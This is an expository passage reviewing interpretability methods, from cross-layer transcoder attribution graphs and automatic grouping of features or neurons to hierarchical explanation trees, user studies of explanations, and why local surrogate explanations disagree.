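Ameisen and colleagues compare their transcoder with per-layer transcoders, whose features each contribute to only one layer. They use the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the network completes with "telephone".

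| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in the replacement score could come almost entirely from differences in path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If those lengths also held here, the calculation from the three-step example would give 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer ones, close to the published scores.

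But a shorter path isn't always more accurate. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph reduces them all to features in the first layer. The per-layer features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the network works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. So a graph can get a higher replacement score by leaving out steps that the network takes.

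Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. The table shows the effect for another acronym prompt.

| Influence threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Neither score accounts for what the graph omits because the attention patterns are frozen. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the network recognised 1945 as the right year. No error term represents this missing step, so a graph could still score well without it.

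### Changing the features

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by altering features in the original network and checking whether the effects match it. They usually reverse the activation of every feature in a supernode, calculate how this changes the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed while the later layers run. They keep the attention patterns frozen.

For the acronym, suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial, and the "say DA_" supernode responded to both "Digital" and "Analytics". But suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. They attribute this to the supernode having only one feature and acting only indirectly. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers where the intervention affected the output most, which made their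 account easier to confirm.

Some of the agreement is almost automatic because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another feature depends on the same weights that produced the edge between them. Whether the later effects also match is a better test. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The results support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of the last digit.

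Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same internal changes in the network and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. This comparison measures fidelity on nearby altered internal states, where a match is not guaranteed as it is on the original prompt.

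### Automatic grouping

Annotating an attribution graph by hand can take one or two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Recent methods group features automatically, using different definitions of similarity.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the network's own neurons by what activates them and what they do. For each prompt, they calculate how much every token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. They compare two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $r$, and of their output profiles, $q$. After setting negative values to zero, they take the harmonic mean:

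$$S = \frac{2\, r_+\, q_+}{r_+ + q_+}$$

Two neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects, say $r = 0.9$ and $q = -0.8$, therefore have a similarity of 0, whereas an ordinary mean of the adjusted values would be 0.45. ADAG averages $S$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear and divides the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses. Because of this averaging, the groups describe a set of related prompts more than any single prompt.

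Arora and colleagues propose that neurons in a group should have similar roles, no group should dominate, and neurons with opposite effects should be in different groups. They measure how similar the roles are with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are closer to their own group than to any other. The table shows some of their results for 64 groups on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

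| Method | Unevenness of group sizes | Silhouette | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean and no normalisation | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

The second row has the best silhouette score but does much worse on the other two measures, so the best choice depends on which property matters most. Even the best silhouette score indicates considerable overlap between groups. The score is also calculated from the same profiles that formed the groups, so it doesn't test whether the profiles describe the neurons well. Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering, builds a tree. Its poor results don't show that trees are unsuitable, because it used the profiles joined end to end, without ADAG's similarity measure.

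ADAG also uses language models to describe each group and to predict its profile from the description alone. On eight groups, predictions of output effects from ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.65 for predictions from human descriptions. For inputs, both averaged about 0.78. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on this test, which may give it an advantage over people.

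Patel and colleagues group features by meaning instead. GPT-5 mini, a language model, describes each feature from five texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. It starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph.

The automatic groups were compared with human supernodes on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick out the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups, 81% with automatic groups made from the top 50 features, and 22% with random groups. This test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, which the automatic method is designed to find. People may group features that have little in common except their role in the prompt. When the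 test replaced descriptions with texts that activate the features, human and automatic groups both scored 82%.

The other experiment by Patel and colleagues gives better evidence that the groups affect the network's output. They used 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas before naming the capital. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last one no relevant features remained after pruning. Switching these groups off reduced the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation increased it. But researchers already knew what to look for in this task. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The grouping also ignores the features' layers, positions and connections, so rewiring the same set of features would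 not change the language model's input.

An intervention can also succeed just because it changes many influential features. Birardi and Paulo (2025) control for this in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They name each feature by the tokens that activate it most or that it seems to promote, and group features with the same name and role. To test the groups, they suppress the features for one entity, amplify those for another, and compare the effect with that of changing a set of high-influence features with the same total influence. If changing the named groups has no greater effect than changing this set, the effect is not evidence for the grouping.

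NeurFlow (ICLR 2025) applies a similar idea to image networks. It identifies the most important neurons, clusters them by function and connects the groups across layers. It does this for a whole class of images, so its groups are not local to one image, and a neuron that matters for the class may contribute little to a particular prediction.

### Neurons as units

ADAG groups neurons, while Ameisen and colleagues avoid using neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread each concept over many neurons.

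In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenges this view and argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in language models have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the overall account a working hypothesis.

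A local proxy only needs a neuron to have a clear role on the prompt in question, even if that role differs on other prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide more direct evidence about this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic publication. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They examined what neurons add to the network's internal state as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two prompts that have little in common, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John", so a method that grouped neurons by such descriptions could easily misplace it. ADAG's output profiles would include the effect.

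Shone and Dunlap also found that making a network get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. This supports using neurons as the items to group, but one neuron will rarely explain a prediction by itself. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that single neurons can steer a network's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

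Grouping matters more in larger networks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested how many neurons a network needs by keeping only the most active ones. In one Qwen model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer increased the prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Using neurons avoids the transcoder's errors, but nobody could read a graph that large without grouping or heavy pruning.

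Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes research that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to find the causes of specific unwanted behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

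## How people read the trees

Several research groups have tested tree-based explanations on people. Participants in the ACD study saw whole hierarchies, while those in the HEDGE and xAiTrees studies saw short phrases or highlighted pictures taken from the hierarchies. The tasks ranged from ranking displays by trust to guessing what the network had predicted.

### The diagram

Singh and colleagues draw ACD's tree for a sentence in rows, with single words at the bottom, the phrases selected so far in each row above, and the whole sentence at the top. In one example, "classic disney adaptation" becomes "classic disney adaptation of j.m. barrie" two rows higher. Each group's colour shows its score, with blue for positive, white for neutral and red for negative. The whole sentence's score is the network's output, so the top row also reveals the prediction.

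Other papers use other colours. Jin and colleagues show positive phrases in red and negative ones in blue, while Chen and colleagues show positive ones in green and negative ones in red.

The diagram for a photograph is more complicated. It starts with heat maps for the network's five highest-scoring classes, again in blue and red. The next row shows the patches that ACD has grown at successive rounds. Here the colours only match the patches to lines in the chart underneath, which gives each patch's score for the different classes. They don't show how positive or negative a patch is.

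In Zhang and colleagues' tree of training images, green lines mark the path that fits the new photograph. This path shows which group of training images the photograph resembles, not how its parts combine.

### A film review and a hockey puck

Singh and colleagues use one tree to diagnose a mistake by a sentiment LSTM, which classed a negative film review as positive. The reviewer complains that a great ensemble cast can't lift the film out of the ordinary. In the tree, "a great ensemble cast" is positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" is negative, as a person would expect. The mistake appears only when the two phrases are joined and the combined phrase is positive. They infer that the LSTM has wrongly learned a positive interaction between the phrases.

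The colours alone don't establish this. If the phrases score 3 and −1 separately and 2 together, their interaction is 2 − (3 − 1) = 0, and the praise outweighs the criticism. If they score 1 and −3 separately and 2 together, the interaction is 2 − (1 − 3) = 4. In both trees, a blue phrase and a red phrase combine into a blue sentence. But the problem in the first tree is that the network gives the criticism too little weight, while the problem in the second is how the network combines the phrases. A reader has to compare the sizes of the scores to tell these apart.

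The red phrase's contextual decomposition score can depend on the rest of the sentence, so the network might not class the phrase as negative by itself. Running the network on the phrase alone would test this.

Their other example is a photograph of a hockey player that VGG-16 labels "puck". ACD finds one patch on the puck and another on the player's skates. The score for "puck" stands out from the scores for the other top classes only after these patches merge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to treat skates as strong evidence for a puck. They call this dataset bias, which they consider reasonable for ImageNet but possibly undesirable elsewhere.

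The merged patch is larger than the puck patch and may include some of the ice between the puck and the skates. Singh and colleagues note that the score for "puck" rises as ACD selects more pixels, so size alone could explain part of the increase. Adding an equally large patch of ice to the puck would help check this. The claim about dataset bias goes further because it concerns the training data and how the network treats other photographs. Testing it would require pictures of pucks without skates and of skates without pucks.

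### Misleading features of the display

The rows are rounds of the clustering algorithm, not stages of the network's calculation. An LSTM reads "not very good" from left to right, so it processes "not" first, even though the tree [not [very good]] adds that word last. An image network processes all the patches of a photograph in parallel. HEDGE's rounds run in the opposite direction from ACD's. Chen and colleagues encourage readers to confuse the two when they write that BERT "captures the key phrase not a bad at step 1" and therefore predicts correctly. Step 1 is HEDGE's first cut, and BERT has no corresponding step.

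Readers may also assume that words share a box because the network connects them. ACD and HEDGE can group only adjacent words, so part of the pattern comes from word order. Neighbouring words seem to influence readers even without boxes. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), people rated how important a word was in a sentence with randomised colouring. The colouring of adjacent words affected the ratings, and the effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether it formed a phrase with the rated word. A tree marks such phrases explicitly, which could strengthen the effect, but the experiment did not test trees.

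A phrase that makes sense to a reader may still misrepresent the network. Singh and colleagues list the highest-scoring phrases from many ACD trees, such as "a pretty amazing accomplishment" and "bleak and desperate", and count their obvious sentiment as evidence for the method. But scoring phrases with a list of positive and negative words, compiled without any network, would pick out similar ones. "Sleep", one of the three most negative single words, is more informative. It is neutral in ordinary use, so its negative score is evidence of what this network learned from film reviews.

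Chen and colleagues rely on plausibility when they compare HEDGE with ACD on a negative review that an LSTM classified as positive. HEDGE marks "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, while ACD does the reverse. They call HEDGE correct and ACD incorrect because of what the words mean in English. But the LSTM misclassified the review, so it may have treated the words wrongly too. Both methods could also be accurate, because HEDGE scores each word alone and ACD scores it within the sentence.

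### Choosing a network and trusting it

The ACD study had 11 participants, all graduate students at the researchers' institution who had taken a class in machine learning. Singh and colleagues made a weaker copy of each network by shuffling some of its weights. This lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on sentiment, from 97.7% to 79.6% on handwritten digits, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet photographs. In each question, the students saw explanations of both networks' predictions on two examples and chose the network they thought was more accurate. Each network was right about one of the two examples, so the students couldn't choose by counting mistakes.

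Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each combination of dataset and explanation method. The methods were ACD, contextual decomposition without a hierarchy, occlusion, and integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the instance.

On sentiment, the students did significantly better with ACD than with occlusion or integrated gradients, but not significantly better than with contextual decomposition alone. The comparison with contextual decomposition matters most for judging the tree, because ACD uses the same kind of scores and adds a hierarchy. On digits, the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, the students beat guessing only with ACD, but its advantage over the other methods was only suggestive (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would double the p-values.

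Each method received only 33 answers per dataset, all about the same three sets of examples. Even if those answers were independent, the students would need 22 correct to beat guessing at the 5% level. A different choice of examples could easily have changed the result.

Choosing between two networks is still a useful task, because an explanation that ignored the network would look the same for both, and the students would have to guess. The task measures how well people can spot a damaged network. But they may do so by choosing the network whose highlighted words or patches look more sensible, and that strategy could fail with an accurate network that relies on odd evidence. For instance, someone who thought only the puck should count might reject a network for using the skates.

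For the trust question, the students ranked the four explanations of each of nine predictions by how much each explanation made them trust the network. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 is best. It ranked significantly higher than every other method on ImageNet and sentiment (p < 0.005), but on digits it ranked significantly higher than only occlusion.

All nine predictions were correct, and the students were told in the instructions that the predictions came from "the good model". The rankings therefore measure which display is most reassuring when trust is already justified. An explanation that made wrong predictions equally convincing would have scored just as well. Some image displays also had an extra row of patches, so the students may have been able to recognise ACD or preferred it because it showed more.

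Jin and colleagues repeated the trust ranking with their own methods. On film reviews classified by BERT, people ranked SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05). Every explanation of a sentence used the same tree, taken from the sentence's grammar, so this result compares only the scores and colours of phrases and doesn't test how a clustering algorithm chooses phrases. In a separate task, identifying relations between people or organisations in a text, the trees came from clustering, and people ranked SCD well above both contextual decomposition and feeding the network the phrase by itself (p < 10⁻⁶).

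### Guessing a prediction from a short phrase

Chen and colleagues asked nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 film reviews. For each review and method, the workers saw the phrase with the highest score and answered "positive", "negative" or, if they couldn't tell, "N/A". ACD and HEDGE sometimes give very long phrases, so the researchers limited their phrases to five words. The coherence score is the share of guesses that matched the network's predictions.

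| Method | Coherence |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.82 |
| ACD | 0.68 |

HEDGE's lead over LIME is four reviews in a hundred, and Chen and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty. Removing single words, which requires no tree, did better than ACD. Nobody in the study saw a tree, so the scores don't measure whether the hierarchy helped.

The task also has two shortcuts. The workers saw the review as well as the phrase, and the LSTM classified 87% of the reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the phrase and judged every review correctly would have scored 0.87. Workers could also guess from the sentiment of the phrase. HEDGE's top phrase is the one that, by itself, most favours the predicted class, so for a "negative" prediction they would probably see something negative. They could then guess correctly without learning why the network made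 that prediction.

The workers don't seem to have relied mainly on the full reviews, as the results for other networks show.

| Network | Accuracy | Coherence with HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.97 | 0.75 |

If people had judged the reviews and ignored the phrases, they should have done best with BERT. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The five-word limit is another possible explanation, because a short phrase may leave out the context that decided the prediction. When Chen and colleagues scattered a phrase's words through the text, BERT's predictions fell much more than those of the other networks, which they take as a sign that BERT uses more context.

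A later study of bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), separately records whether people guess the network's answer and whether they identify the bird correctly. When the network is wrong, anyone who correctly guesses its answer has misidentified the bird. Participants also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. With the paper's own method, average confidence was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. That difference is more useful than a general rise in trust, because people were less sure when they were wrong.

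### Finding planted biases in image networks

Rodrigues and colleagues gave people a harder task in the 2024 version of their xAiTrees work. They trained three networks on biased data to tell cats from dogs. In one dataset every cat was on a cushion, in another every dog appeared with a grid, and in the third every cat appeared with a person. They then showed 34 volunteers five photographs with explanations for each network and method, and asked what the highlighted regions referred to. Over half of the volunteers were not AI experts.

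The table shows the percentage of volunteers who detected and identified each bias. Volunteers "detected" a bias if they named it or said that the network focused on the background, and "identified" it only if they named it. Tree-CaOC and IG-Tree-CaOC are versions of xAiTrees, the first based on visible edges and the second on pixel influence. Both rank images by their score for the class, then score a region by how far covering it moves the photograph in that ranking. The table also includes ACE, a method that looks for visual concepts across many images, for comparison.

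| Method | Cushions | Grids | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-CaOC | 46.9 / 18.8 | 59.4 / 46.9 | 57.6 / 36.4 |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 0.0 / 0.0 | 29.4 / 26.5 | 57.6 / 39.4 |
| LIME | 14.7 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 50.0 / 35.3 |
| ACE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.7 / 44.1 | 11.8 / 5.9 |

Tree-CaOC was the most consistent method, but ACE led slightly on detecting the grids and IG-Tree-CaOC on identifying the people. Rodrigues and colleagues nonetheless say that Tree-CaOC had the highest results for all three biases. Fewer than half of the volunteers identified any of the biases with Tree-CaOC, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. In the abstract of the 2026 published version, they still say that the explanations help identify biases.

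Unlike the trust rankings, this study has a known answer, but the answer describes the training data. A network trained on cats with cushions might still rely mostly on the cat. With IG-Tree-CaOC, 87.9% of the volunteers thought the explanation for this network highlighted the animal. The study counts these responses as failures, although they could be right about the network.

The most recent study of this kind again measured preferences. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) calculate Owen values along a tree that merges image regions by colour and shape. They asked 20 people to rank four heat maps for each of four photographs by how helpful they were for understanding a prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map, and 10% for LIME. Rashid and colleagues conclude that people find ShapBPT's explanations the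 most useful, but the participants didn't use the heat maps for a task. ShapBPT's regions follow the outlines of objects, so people may have preferred its heat maps because they look tidier.

### Predicting what the network will do next

People who understand a network should be able to predict its behaviour, which researchers call simulatability. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, then predict what happens when the input changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare explanations of language models.

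In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed tests that remove the shortcuts in the HEDGE study. In their forward test, people studied explanations of some inputs and then predicted the network's outputs for others, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The counterfactual test used edited versions of the explained inputs, and half of the edits changed the network's prediction. Hase and Bansal also ensured that the network was wrong as often as it was right, so that knowing the true answer didn't help. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, which gave a baseline.

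They collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They asked the undergraduates to predict how networks would classify film reviews and, from tables of personal data, people's incomes. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction; a prototype model, which shows a similar known example; and a decision-boundary method, which shows edits that would reverse the prediction. They also tested a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns group the same responses differently from the last two.

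| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

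Only two of these 20 results are significant: LIME on tabular data and the prototype model on counterfactuals. If none of the explanations helped, about one in 20 would be significant by chance. The intervals are wide enough to include moderate benefits, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. They found no evidence that people predicted the model's output more accurately when they gave higher ratings. On text, raising a rating from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations but produced no clear gain in accuracy. These results weaken the case for using trust and preference rankings as evidence that people understand a network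 better.

One of their failures shows a difficulty that clustering trees would share. The network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given tiny weights to the words that changed, so its explanation didn't suggest a reversal. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with the various explanations were correct. A tree would give a score for "rich with human events", but no rule for scoring "vibrant with devoid events".

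Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. GPT-4's own written explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. People first saw each question without an explanation, so seeing it again may account for part of the extra confidence. Sometimes a convincing detail led someone to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One participant read that mail carriers had been compared with more dangerous jobs and assumed GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. These were written explanations, but a sensible-looking phrase in a tree could mislead people in the same way.

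Hong and Roth also used language models in place of people. The explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

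In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can predict a classifier's output without relying on explanations. They tested explanations of text classifiers, including LIME's, on inputs that the classifier got wrong half the time. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so the language models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

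Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only matched each label to its real class name. It gave no information about how the classifier worked, but it outperformed every other concept-based explanation. They recommend including such a dummy in these tests, along with more examples of the classifier's errors and several language models. For a clustering tree, a suitable dummy would be the top row alone, which shows the prediction without any of the groups below it.

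## Why competing proxies disagree and what a criterion must fix

Two proxies can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong, because each may be the best approximation for a different set of inputs. The choice between them depends on which inputs matter to the person asking. Other disagreements come from arbitrary rules inside a method, and specifying which inputs matter doesn't resolve those.

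### Two best lines for one function

As an example, a network takes a single input x and outputs ReLU(x), so negative inputs give 0. The instance is x = 0.5, where the output is also 0.5. The proxy is the straight line with the lowest squared error on inputs spread evenly around the instance.

If the inputs lie within 0.5 of the instance, they run from 0 to 1. The ReLU is itself a straight line there, so the proxy has a slope of 1 and no error. If the inputs lie within 2 of the instance, they run from −1.5 to 2.5 and include the flat part of the function. The slope is then

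$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{0.911}{1.333} \approx 0.68$$

A least-squares line passes through the point given by the average input and average output, here (0.5, 0.78). The instance's input is 0.5, so the line predicts 0.78 there, while the network outputs 0.5.

| Proxy | Mean squared error from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error from −1.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 | 0 | 0.281 |
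| Slope 0.68 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

Each line is the best one for its own neighbourhood. Someone who plans to change x slightly should use the line with slope 1. But at x = −1 that line predicts −1, while the flatter line predicts −0.24 and the network outputs 0.

The error measure matters too. Suppose the line has to match the network's slope, rather than its output, across the wide neighbourhood. The ReLU's slope is 1 over 2.5 of the 4 units and 0 over the rest, so the best match is a slope of 2.5/4, or 0.625.

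*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term because closeness can mean geometric distance, similarity of meaning or anything else the user decides. This choice matters in practice. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports that the way LIME samples variants of an input strongly affects how well it approximates the boundary between two classes.

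### Explanation methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do what the two lines do. Each finds the simple model $g$ that minimises an expected loss,

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $x_0$ is the instance and $\xi$ is a random change to it, drawn from a neighbourhood distribution $Z$. In all eight methods, $g$ is linear. The methods differ in how they change the input and in what the proxy has to match.

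| Method | Change to the input | What the proxy matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the input by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switches features off, with more weight on small changes | Outputs |
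| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Fall in output |

This framework also explains why some methods agree. SmoothGrad matches the network's slopes and C-LIME matches its outputs, but with Gaussian noise and enough samples they converge to the same weights.

It does not cover every method. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so its scores can't simply approximate the function. Contextual decomposition has the same problem, as the rewritten version of the four-input function showed. A difference between an ACD tree and an occlusion tree may therefore come partly from ACD's rules for dividing up activations, and no choice of neighbourhood would justify those rules.

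Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any model in $G$ can achieve over all inputs. However accurate a proxy is on its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. To prove this, they find the input where the proxy does worst and take the straight line from the instance to that input as the new neighbourhood. The proxy's error at the far end can't be less than $d(f, G)$, because no model in $G$ has a smaller worst-case error.

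In the ReLU example, if inputs run from −1.5 to 2.5 and the loss is the absolute difference, $d$ is about 0.47. The line with slope 1 is exact between 0 and 1 but off by 1.5 at x = −1.5.

The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the network or the type of input, but its conclusion is weak. The second neighbourhood can depend on the proxy and be as large as necessary, and a single bad input in it is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a proxy fails on any inputs that a user cares about. If the network itself belongs to $G$, then $d$ is 0 and the theorem is trivial. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile, and the two lines support that conclusion more directly than the theorem does.

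A richer family of proxies reduces $d$. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces the linear proxy with regression splines, which are pieces joined at hinges, and reports an average error 32% lower than that of earlier local methods. A hinge is a shifted ReLU, so such a proxy could fit the ReLU example exactly on both neighbourhoods. But the reader then has to understand several pieces instead of one slope.

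To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a rule they call model recovery, which says that if the network is as simple as the proxy, the method should return the network itself. For $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 2$, methods that add noise return the true weight, 3, while methods that scale the input or switch it off return 3 × 2 = 6. Han and colleagues therefore recommend adding noise when features are continuous. Switching features off can also make a varying function look constant. For example, $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ is 0 whether $x$ stays at 1 or is switched off to 0.

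For features that are either present or absent, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, all of which would recover a linear network exactly. On text, the three can still disagree. In "not very good", occlusion gives "good" a weight of −2, KernelSHAP gives it 0.5, and LIME with equal weights on all eight deletion patterns gives it 0.75. The rule therefore leaves most of the decision open for text. It also rules out useful answers, such as the 6 in the first example, which is wrong as a slope but is exactly how far the output falls when x goes from 2 to 0. Han and colleagues accept that the user still has to pick the neighbourhood that suits the context.

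Their experiments show that the same choice affects evaluation. They explained 100 of a neural network's predictions of national life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output if the method is good. When they set these features to zero, the methods that scale inputs or switch them off did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Such a test partly measures whether it changes inputs in the same way as the method. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, similarly warn that these tests may favour particular methods.

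### How often methods disagree

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neural network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. For one patient the network classed as diabetic, SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) and integrated gradients both counted the glucose level as evidence for diabetes. But SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counted it as evidence for.

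Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted methods as disagreeing if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

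Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

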